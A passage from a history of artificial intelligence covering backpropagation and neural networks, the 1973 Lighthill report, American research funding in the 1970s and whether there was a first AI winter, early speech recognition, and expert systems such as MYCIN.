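The missing method had to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. This is hard with threshold units because a slight change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, so it doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. Backpropagation replaces the threshold's abrupt jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. If *z* is a unit's total input minus its threshold, its output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Every small change in a weight then produces a small change in the error, and calculus gives its size and direction.

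Training repeats four steps:

1. Present an example and calculate the outputs of the hidden units, then the output *o* of the final unit.
2. Compare *o* with the target *t* and calculate the output unit's error signal, (t − o) × o × (1 − o).
3. Pass this signal backwards. For a hidden unit with output *h*, multiply the error signal of each unit it feeds by the weight of the connection, add the results, and multiply by h × (1 − h).
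4. Change every weight by η × the error signal of the unit at its receiving end × the activity it carried.

When both inputs to the exclusive-or network are on, the target is 0. If the output is 0.8, the hidden unit's output is 0.5 and the weight between them is −2, then the output unit's error signal is (0 − 0.8) × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.128. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.128) = 0.064. With η at 1, the weight from the hidden unit to the output falls from −2 to −2.064, and the weights from the two inputs to the hidden unit rise by 0.064. The hidden unit becomes more active and suppresses the output more strongly, as it did in the hand-built network. One backward pass gives the right direction to change every weight, however many there are.

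Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard thesis, where he applied it to political forecasting. He told Olazaran that he had shown Minsky an early version in about 1970 as a way round the limits described in *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky also remembered the idea, which he called "certainly trivial". He said it typically needed 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for it. He also expected training to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though better ones existed.

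David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, published in Nature in 1986. In one example, a network had to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre, which no network without hidden units can do. Theirs learned to do it with two hidden units after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, or 91,200 presentations. Minsky was therefore about right about how much computation was needed, but by 1986 computers could handle it. Researchers adopted backpropagation because it usually worked, although it has no guarantee like the one Rosenblatt proved for a single layer and did not come with the powerful convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought possible.

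### From postcodes to photographs

A few researchers had kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, many of them in Europe and Japan and closer to psychology or brain research than to AI. They included Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. The revival also took place mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. Other researchers worked in engineering departments or in industry.

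At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect a stroke in one place can also detect it elsewhere. This addressed the weakness Rosenblatt had described in 1958. In 1989 they reported that a network trained on 7,291 digits from postcodes on mail that had passed through Buffalo misread 5 percent of 2,007 new ones.

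In 1996 the company NCR built a later version into its cheque-reading machines. LeCun's group reported in 1998 that the system read 82 percent of business cheques correctly, got 1 percent wrong and left the other 17 percent for people to check. By then it was reading several million cheques a day.

This success did little for the standing of neural networks within AI. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech-recognition system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade, according to an account that Haigh cites in Communications of the ACM. Yet when the chair of the main European AI conference tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. Many had long called their work machine learning or pattern recognition instead of AI.

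The result that changed most minds came in 2012, in an annual contest to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million weights. The team trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five or six days using two graphics processors, chips made for video games.

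AlexNet came forty-three years after *Perceptrons*, but neglect explains only part of that gap. Werbos had a usable training method by 1974, so with more interest and money, researchers might have reached the results of 1986 up to twelve years earlier. AlexNet's success with photographs would have been much harder to bring forward, because it also needed cheap, fast processors and over a million labelled images. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, thought that even with more money, a large perceptron in the 1960s would have been "pointless".

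## The Lighthill report and Britain in 1973

Early in 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of science in British universities, published a survey of AI by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and aircraft noise. The ALPAC report had dealt with one application of AI, and *Perceptrons* with one kind of machine. Lighthill, who had never worked in the field, questioned whether AI was a coherent subject. A good deal of AI research in Britain continued after his report, though many histories say that the report ended it.

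### The quarrel at Edinburgh

Britain's leading AI group was at the University of Edinburgh. Donald Michie, a wartime code-breaker at Bletchley Park, had started it in a flat in 1963. Three years later Richard Gregory, a psychologist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, left Cambridge to join him in a new department with a large SRC grant. Michie wanted to discover design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use programs as models of human perception and thought. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes serious disagreement about the aims of AI from the start and growing disharmony among the founders. Gregory left in 1970, and Howe took over his group.

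According to Howe, the SRC asked for the report because it had learned of this discord, but in his introduction Lighthill mentions only a growing number of grant applications. Edinburgh was also pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, and Lighthill finished the survey in July 1972. He called it a "highly personal view" of how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

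*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the SRC gave this apparently independent report a "preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong one. Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, claiming that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. A steer alone does not prove that motive, and the SRC's own advisers disagreed with one another. In 1972 its long-range computing panel recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Lighthill was content with what happened to Michie, writing to the SRC's successor in 1982 that his report had allowed AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

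Agar also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research was tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it in a form engine designers would understand.

### The case against the bridge

The SRC printed the survey with four replies, all of which appear in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI research into three categories:

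- **A, advanced automation:** machines that take over particular jobs from people, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating or working out the structure of molecules.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models of vision, memory, language or parts of the brain, for comparison with experiments.
- **B, the bridge between A and C:** an activity he also called "building robots".

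Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. A chess program therefore belonged in category B, along with Edinburgh's Freddy, a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. Agar points out that Michie had drawn almost the same map in 1964, with two large areas joined by a bridge labelled with a question mark.

Lighthill thought that categories A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. Work in category B could be justified only by what it contributed to the other two, and he argued that it contributed little. Programs succeeded when their designers supplied a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. DENDRAL, for example, could infer molecular structures from mass-spectrometer readings because its designers had studied the relevant chemistry in detail. The best chess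 programs played like an experienced club amateur, and Lighthill attributed most of their skill to the people who had designed the formula for scoring positions. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed. Without general methods, he concluded, there was nothing to hold the field together. He predicted that within 25 years automation would join engineering and brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology.

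A recent program by Terry Winograd at MIT was the hardest case for Lighthill. It conversed in typed English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, followed instructions to move them and asked questions when an instruction was ambiguous. Lighthill called the work brilliant, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks. He expected any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject to run into the combinatorial explosion, which he considered the main general cause of AI's disappointments.

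### How a search explodes

Suppose a program has to find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. If it has *n* choices at each step and the sequence has *r* steps, the number of possible sequences is

n × n × … × n = nʳ

Ten choices at each of ten steps give 10¹⁰ sequences, or ten billion. A computer that checks a million a second gets through them in under three hours. With fifteen steps there are 10¹⁵ sequences, and the same computer needs about 32 years.

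Faster machines help little. A machine a thousand times faster finishes the fifteen-step search in under twelve days, but three more steps bring the time back to 32 years. This is why programs that did well on toy problems often failed on slightly larger ones.

AI researchers relied on heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding where to look. If a heuristic picks the two most promising of the ten choices at each step, only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sequences remain, and searching them takes a thirtieth of a second. But the heuristic may discard the right answer. If it keeps the correct choice 95 percent of the time at each step, it will keep the whole correct sequence of fifteen less than half the time. Good heuristics therefore require knowledge of the problem, which in 1972 came from people.

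Some ways of shortening the search carry no such risk. In a two-player game, a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already considered. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. In the best case, it cuts the 10¹⁵ final positions of a fifteen-move search to about 110 million, which takes less than two minutes. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with the length of the search, and at thirty moves even the best case takes more than sixty years.

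### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest defence of category B. He said B should stand for "basic" research, whose purpose was to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not animals use them or industry wants them. He regarded the combinatorial explosion as Lighthill's only serious argument, but said researchers had known about it for years and had developed heuristics in response. Nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would go, so he called Lighthill's doubts about them "almost an act of faith". Sutherland also defended building actual robots. Until researchers connected cameras to computers, they had not realised how messy most images are, because people had been tidying up the input without noticing.

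Sutherland, however, judged much of British AI to be about seven years behind the main American laboratories and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million. He wanted to send young researchers to the United States and buy a PDP-10 for them to use when they returned.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that several ideas the field claimed, including some of Sutherland's examples, had come from elsewhere in computing. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities, but he thought it would be disastrous to stop supporting all of them. Longuet-Higgins also welcomed most of the report, although he had helped to found the Edinburgh department. He thought AI was valuable mainly because programs make precise theories of the mind possible, and he suggested the name "cognitive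 science" for this study.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions, although Lighthill had read their work and listed several of them by name. He also asked why Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot research. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, since both are equipment for testing theories. He argued that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight. He hoped AI would develop a comparable theory of intelligence, although he admitted that the theory was still primitive.

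On 9 May 1973, Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, at the Royal Institution in London. The BBC televised the debate, in which Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. A week later, eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers about the report.

In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy argued that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's main subject, the structure of information and of problem solving. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had also pointed out that conventional engineering had already produced a system that landed aircraft more safely than pilots could. McCarthy replied that such a system had radio signals to guide it to a straight runway, which other people had guaranteed to be clear, and that landing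 on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI.

McCarthy conceded that the field had been only moderately successful. Too many papers, he wrote, announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also criticised colleagues who had invented supposedly universal problem-solving schemes and published forecasts based on them. McCarthy had been too optimistic himself. He had bet £250 that a chess program would beat David Levy, a Scottish master, by 1978, and he lost.

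### Which criticisms held up

Lighthill's scepticism about timing was justified. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported the more common conclusion that no general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge was likely in the twentieth century, and none appeared. The mathematical limits he described for exhaustive search also still hold.

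Lighthill's forecast was least accurate about particular applications, and some of those he dismissed arrived within the 25 years it covered. He called the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but the cheque-reading machines of the 1990s could do it. He thought learning methods for speech were feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", but home computers could take dictation before the end of the 1990s.

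Chess supports both sides. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people had largely designed. This is close to how Lighthill described chess programs, although he had found their results discouraging. In 2017, the London company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions and choose promising moves by playing against itself. People supplied the rules of the game and the learning method, but no chess strategy. AlphaZero still had to search, but it used the heuristics it had learned to avoid the combinatorial explosion.

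Lighthill reasoned that because programs need detailed knowledge, people must supply it. Bar-Hillel had made the same inference in his argument about translation. Lighthill had reasonable evidence for it in 1972, when learning programs were weak, and his case against general methods depended on it. General learning methods have since undermined the inference, and a few of them now underlie the best systems for language, speech and images.

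Lighthill's prediction that the field would split apart was right for a time. By the 1990s, researchers in speech, vision and robotics often had little to do with one another, but neural networks later gave them a common method. These networks began as simplified models of nerve cells, and the convolutional networks that read cheques also drew on discoveries about the visual cortex. In Lighthill's terms, an idea from category C had become a technology in category A, the kind of exchange he had doubted the bridge could produce.

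### What Britain cut and what survived

According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, the government based its decision to end support for AI at most British universities on the report. Agar's reinterpretation is mainly about why Lighthill wrote what he did, so it does not refute this claim about the consequences. Howe, who worked at Edinburgh throughout, recalls a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment that lasted a decade. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) also describes the years after the report as lean, with only four academic staff in the Edinburgh department in 1979.

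The report was not the only cause of that decline. Gregory had left before Lighthill began, and the remaining founders were still quarrelling. In 1974 a university committee recommended keeping AI but reorganising it. Edinburgh then formed a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Two more senior researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to the university's computer science department in 1979. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give the SRC's spending before and after 1973, so staff numbers are a better guide to the damage than spending.

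Robotics seems to have suffered most, as one would expect from Lighthill's criticisms. Freddy II, which could assemble a wooden toy from a heap of parts, ran until 1976, but robotics is absent from Howe's list of the department's main research over the following years. Other work did well:

- David Warren and his colleagues developed an efficient version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They wrote it for the DECsystem-10, the type of computer that Sutherland and Michie had asked for.
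- Alan Bundy's group built a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. It used knowledge about how to solve problems to control its search, a direct response to the combinatorial explosion.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped to make backpropagation famous, completed his doctorate on computer vision in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins's supervision.
- The department began teaching AI to undergraduates in 1974, and four members of the group turned their course into a textbook.

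### The Alvey programme

British funding recovered after about ten years. In September 1982 the SRC's successor held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the words artificial intelligence. A month later a review by Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had supported Lighthill in 1973, but by 1982 companies were becoming interested in expert systems, and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project.

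The government responded to Japan in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a five-year plan for computing research. It had a budget of about £350 million, of which the government was to pay £200 million and industry the rest. AI received only part of this, since the programme also covered microchips, software engineering and interface design. Howe reports that the department's academic staff at Edinburgh grew from 4 to 15. The university also opened a centre for speech technology, with Alvey money for a project on recognising continuous speech in real time.

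Edinburgh's work in the lean years had contributed to this recovery, because Warren's version of Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese project that prompted Britain to act. The new funding partly reflected Lighthill's views, since it favoured joint projects between universities and companies with practical problems to solve. It also paid for a revival of robotics at Edinburgh, including research on automated assembly, the task for which Michie's group had built Freddy II.

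## The American cuts of the 1970s, and whether there was a first winter

Writers who date the first AI winter from 1974 usually blame the Lighthill report in Britain and cuts by ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which became DARPA in 1972. The American cuts could have done more damage than the report, because ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Several leading laboratories lost funding in the 1970s. But the number of people interested in AI was growing quickly, and Haigh denies that there was a winter.

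### Money without competition

ARPA opened its computing office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, who had taught at MIT and worked for the military contractor BBN. The office funded research groups it trusted and let them decide how to use the money. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, the groups faced no formal competitive review and did not have to promise specific results. Most of the AI money went to MIT and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon was also receiving a substantial amount by the 1970s.

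The people involved knew one another well. Licklider later ran Project MAC at MIT, which ARPA funded and which included Minsky's AI group. He then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh concedes this looks "a little too cozy by modern standards", but he credits the same office with spectacular early successes in time-sharing, computer graphics and the network that became the internet.

This arrangement let researchers work on hard problems for years, but it left them dependent on one sponsor. They needed expensive computers and had little to sell to companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the obvious civilian alternative, made few grants for computing research in the 1960s. A policy change in a single office could therefore hurt all the leading laboratories at once.

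### The law of 1969

Haigh writes that Congress restricted ARPA to military research in 1973, while other accounts date the change to 1969. The statutes support the earlier date. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Many members of Congress thought the armed forces had gained too much influence over universities during the Vietnam War. The clause is usually called the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. However, The Harvard Crimson credited it to Senator J. William Fulbright in *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969), and doubted that it would end most of Harvard's defence grants.

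The strict wording applied only to money authorised for that fiscal year. In October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* set a weaker test, under which a project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. In the same act, Congress said that more of the government's support for basic science should go through the NSF. The defence authorisation act of November 1973, *Public Law 93-155*, contains no such restriction. A clause in one of the separate acts that appropriate the money might explain the 1973 date, but by then the requirement was four years old.

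The law had little immediate effect on ARPA. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to find out how the Defense Department had applied it. According to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. The disqualified projects that still had money for fiscal year 1970 accounted for about 2 percent of that year's research funds. The Navy, for example, dropped a 14-year-old project on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

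ARPA disqualified none of its projects. GAO found that ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the armed services had, and questioned a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. ARPA's director told Congress that he had already turned the agency towards defence needs in late 1967 and early 1968. He said the law's main effect was that ARPA had to put each project's military relevance in writing.

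This makes it hard to blame the law alone for cuts that came several years later. The law could still have contributed, because laboratories now had to justify every new or extended project in military terms, and a less sympathetic director could apply that test more strictly.

### Speech Understanding Research

Some of the money went to projects with definite targets. In 1971 ARPA began Speech Understanding Research, a five-year programme that cost about $3 million a year. It did so even though John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, had published a scathing letter about speech recognition in 1969, and Bell Labs, where he was an executive, had stopped working on it.

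A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon set the targets. The machine had to understand connected speech, which is much harder to understand than separate words because speakers run words together and change their sounds. Researchers expected the machine to need knowledge of the language as well as the sound. In one experiment, experts reading printed traces of speech made errors on about a quarter of the individual sounds but identified 96 percent of the words when they could also use vocabulary and grammar.

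ARPA started with five groups building complete systems and cut them to three teams after a review. BBN led one team, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) formed another. The third, at Carnegie Mellon, built two systems. In one of them, Hearsay-II, separate programs handled sounds, words and phrases, and posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard". A word identified with high confidence could then help the grammar program predict the words next to it.

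Carnegie Mellon's other system, Harpy, was simpler and faster. In his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre describes it as the outcome of a comparison between two earlier programs, Hearsay-1 and Dragon. Hearsay-1 represented knowledge as procedures, while Dragon represented speech as a network of states, with a probability for each move between states. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped those probabilities.

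Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and rules for how neighbouring words blend into a single network of about 15,000 states. Each path through it spelled out the sounds of one permitted sentence. Recognition then took four steps:

1. Divide the recording into short segments and compare each one with stored patterns of speech sounds.
2. Extend every path still under consideration, and add the match with the next segment to its score.
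3. Drop the paths whose scores have fallen too far behind the best one.
4. At the end of the recording, read off the words along the best path.

The grammar and the third step, now called beam search, limited the combinatorial explosion. With 1,011 words and no grammar, there are about 10¹⁸ possible six-word sentences. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point, which cut the number to about 1.3 billion, and the program followed only the few most promising of these. Like other heuristics, beam search can discard the right answer, for example when a speaker mumbles the first word.

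| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | many | three men and two women |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | about 300 million | about 28 million |

Harpy met the main targets, but these were easier than they look. A sentence counted as understood if the system got the meaning right, even if it got a word wrong. Speakers each had to record about twenty sentences to adjust the system, then use its artificial grammar to ask for documents from a collection. Harpy needed more than a minute on Carnegie Mellon's computer to process one second of speech. BBN's system understood 44 percent of its test sentences and SDC's only 24 percent, though both allowed many more possible words at each point in a sentence.

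In a common account of how the programme ended, from Crevier's history of AI, DARPA had hoped for a system that pilots could command by voice, felt duped when it got one that understood only certain word orders, and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. That date does not fit the programme as a whole. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, Paxton and colleagues, 1976), SRI's final report to DARPA, covers work up to 14 October 1976, the year Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy. The programme therefore ran for its planned five years, and DARPA then declined to pay for a successor.

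Disappointment over the pilots may well have influenced that decision. But the 1971 targets had explicitly allowed an artificial grammar, so the researchers had delivered what DARPA asked for, even though no pilot could have used it.

### IBM's statistical route

IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted a new market for its mainframes, which faced growing competition from smaller computers. Fred Jelinek, who led the research, thought the field relied too much on linguistic expertise, and joked that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. His group used the approach that IBM later applied to translation. Given a sound recording *A*, the program looked for the sequence of words *W* with the highest value of

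P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*)

The first term has the same role as in translation, and the second is now the probability that somebody saying the words would produce that sound. Suppose a word after "the" could be "caught" or "court". The probability of the sound is 0.02 if the word is "caught" and 0.01 if it is "court". In ordinary text, though, the probability that the next word is "caught" is only 0.00001, compared with 0.001 for "court". The products are 0.0000002 and 0.00001, so "court" is fifty times more probable.

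Estimating the first term required a large amount of machine-readable text, which was rare before the web. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case.

For the second term, the group used hidden Markov models, which represent a speech sound as a short chain of states, such as its beginning, middle and end. Each state has a probability of moving to the next and a probability of producing each kind of acoustic measurement. The states are hidden because the computer must infer them from the measurements. Training starts with rough probabilities, uses them to estimate which states produced each part of the recorded speech, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats.

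These models also make an exact search practical. With 100 states and 50 successive measurements, there are up to 100⁵⁰ possible paths. But the next step depends only on the current state, so the program can keep just the best path to each state and discard the rest. It then needs about 100 × 100 × 50, or 500,000, comparisons. In real speech an early word can affect a much later one, so the assumption behind this shortcut is false, but it was close enough to be useful.

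IBM's approach had much in common with work ARPA had funded. James Baker, who wrote Dragon as a student at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM and later helped found the company behind Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Carnegie Mellon eventually adopted statistical learning too. Its Sphinx system, demonstrated in 1987, was the first to recognise large-vocabulary, continuous speech accurately from any speaker, according to Reddy in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*.

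Speech recognition did not stall when DARPA stopped funding it, as IBM's five-thousand-word system of 1984 shows. But only DARPA had called its speech research AI, so people could easily remember the end of its programme as a failure of AI.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 23 percent a year in what should have been the worst years of the winter, compared with about 19 percent a year before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

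Haigh also uses Google's counts of words in English texts. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, after several flat years in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age.

His third piece of evidence, attendance at the main international AI conference, is weaker. He quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who compares the nearly 1,000 people registered in 1977 with the ten pioneers at Dartmouth in 1956. That comparison shows growth over 21 years, but not whether attendance rose or fell after 1973.

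None of these figures measures research directly. A programmer could join SIGART out of curiosity, and some of the mentions of AI in print came from critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972. But a public that had lost interest in AI would have been unlikely to buy books attacking it, and the membership figures would be very surprising if the field had been shrinking.

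### The view from the large laboratories

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a 2023 lecture, Haigh also gives a reason the large laboratories might dominate the field's memory. People with degrees from MIT or Stanford wrote all seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. People from those places later wrote many of the memoirs and histories, so a cut that affected them could look like a cut to AI as a whole.

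Researchers' accounts of the cuts are still evidence. Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, told Crevier that researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration", in which they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one. He recalled that DARPA officials talked of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Moravec was repeating what he had heard, and the threat doesn't show that the cuts were made, but contracts of that size would have paid for much of a laboratory's work.

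Nils Nilsson, who later wrote a history of AI, saw the change at SRI. In 1972, DARPA stopped funding Shakey, the robot he had worked on. His colleagues next built a program to guide an apprentice repairing an air compressor. By the later 1970s, they were working on one that answered questions in English about naval databases.

George Heilmeier, an engineer known for his work on liquid-crystal displays, became DARPA's director in 1975. He wanted to know what each project was trying to do, who would benefit and how anyone would tell whether it had worked. These questions were reasonable for a defence agency to ask, but difficult to answer for a laboratory that had never had to promise a result. That year Licklider, by then back in charge of the computing office, warned the heads of the main AI laboratories that they would have to tie their research more closely to military problems.

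### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that DARPA withdrew much of its open-ended support from leading laboratories, but the size of the cut is uncertain. Congress authorised $450 million for research by the defence agencies, a category that included ARPA, for fiscal year 1970 and $506 million for 1974, a fall of roughly a tenth after inflation. AI received only a small part of this money, so its funding could have fallen much more or hardly at all.

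It is harder to show that total funding for AI collapsed. DARPA itself started a new programme on image understanding in the mid-1970s. The National Institutes of Health paid for a computer at Stanford that medical AI researchers elsewhere could use over a network, and the US Geological Survey and the NSF supported a computer program at SRI for finding mineral deposits. These sponsors generally wanted work on particular problems, so they might have been little help to a researcher who had lost a general grant, but they made AI less dependent on one agency.

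Interest in AI did not fall in the United States in the 1970s. Membership and mentions in print both rose, and researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979. A winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, so the United States did not have one in that decade. Britain came closer, because academic confidence collapsed there after the Lighthill report, but events in the two countries together do not amount to an international winter.

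The best AI systems kept improving during the 1970s. Harpy did things in 1976 that no speech system could do in 1971, and chess programs also became much stronger. But forecasts such as Simon's failed, and mathematicians showed in the 1970s that many of AI's standard problems belong to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Haigh accepts all this, so his disagreement with the traditional account is mainly about whether people's disappointment with AI shrank the field.

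### Counting winters

People use the two winters to argue both that another one is due and that AI always recovers. The first argument depends heavily on how many winters there were. Winters that began in 1974 and 1987 give only one interval, of 13 years, which is too little evidence for a regular cycle, and there is no interval at all if only the second was a real winter.

The argument for recovery loses less. Suppose that every winter has the same unknown chance of ending in recovery, and that before looking at the history someone considers all values of that chance equally likely. After *n* winters that all ended in recovery, the probability that the next one will do so too is

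(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Counting two recoveries gives 75 percent, and counting one gives 67 percent. The more serious weakness is the assumption that all winters are alike. DARPA's policy change in the 1970s hurt a few laboratories while the rest of the field expanded, so AI's survival then is poor evidence about what would happen if nearly every sponsor lost interest at once. It is also no evidence about recovery from a stall, because the best systems kept improving throughout the decade.

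## Expert systems and the collapse of the Lisp machine market

AI first became a sizeable business in the 1980s. Start-ups sold expert systems, tools for building them, and Lisp machines, which were costly workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. The makers of Lisp machines were in serious trouble by 1987, and many of the software companies shrank or turned to other work soon afterwards. The industry faced three problems at once: the hand-written rules in expert systems were hard to keep up to date, ordinary computers had become good enough to replace Lisp machines, and sellers had promised too much.

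### Rules and an inference engine

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds if-then rules about a subject, and the inference engine is a general program that works out which rules apply. A small invented system for diagnosing faults in home heating might have these rules:

1. If the boiler is running and the radiators are cold, then hot water is not reaching the radiators.
2. If hot water is not reaching the radiators and the pump is silent, then the pump has failed.
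3. If the pump has failed and the boiler is less than five years old, then the manufacturer should repair it free of charge.

Suppose a user reports that the boiler is running, the radiators are cold, the pump is silent and the boiler is three years old. The first two facts satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the list of facts. Rule 2 now applies, and then rule 3. Working from facts to conclusions is called forward chaining.

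In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as a free repair, and looks for a rule that would establish it. Rule 3 requires a failed pump, which leads back to rule 2 and then to rule 1. The engine prompts the user for facts only when needed. With either method, it can list the rules it used, so people can check its reasoning.

The engine contains nothing about boilers, and with a different set of rules it could give advice on tax. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford removed the medical rules from a program called MYCIN and kept the rest as Emycin, a "shell" to which other people could add their own rules. A knowledge engineer would interview experts, draft rules, run them on test cases, trace each mistake back through the chain of rules and ask the experts what to change. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred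 well-chosen rules could equal the decisions of a highly capable professional.

### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections, using backward chaining. Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each rule carried a number, called a certainty factor, for how strongly it supported its conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

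a + b × (1 − a)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave 0.8. The formula treated the two rules as independent evidence. If both depended on the same symptom, MYCIN counted it twice and the combined factor was too high, so anyone writing a new rule had to know what evidence the existing rules already used.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Working from the same written summaries, MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended drugs. The researchers added the treatment the hospital had given and put everything into one format. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the recommendations without knowing that a computer had produced some of them.

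The evaluators judged 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five faculty specialists and 30 percent for the student. The drugs MYCIN recommended would have worked against the actual infection in every case, while the student's would have failed in three.

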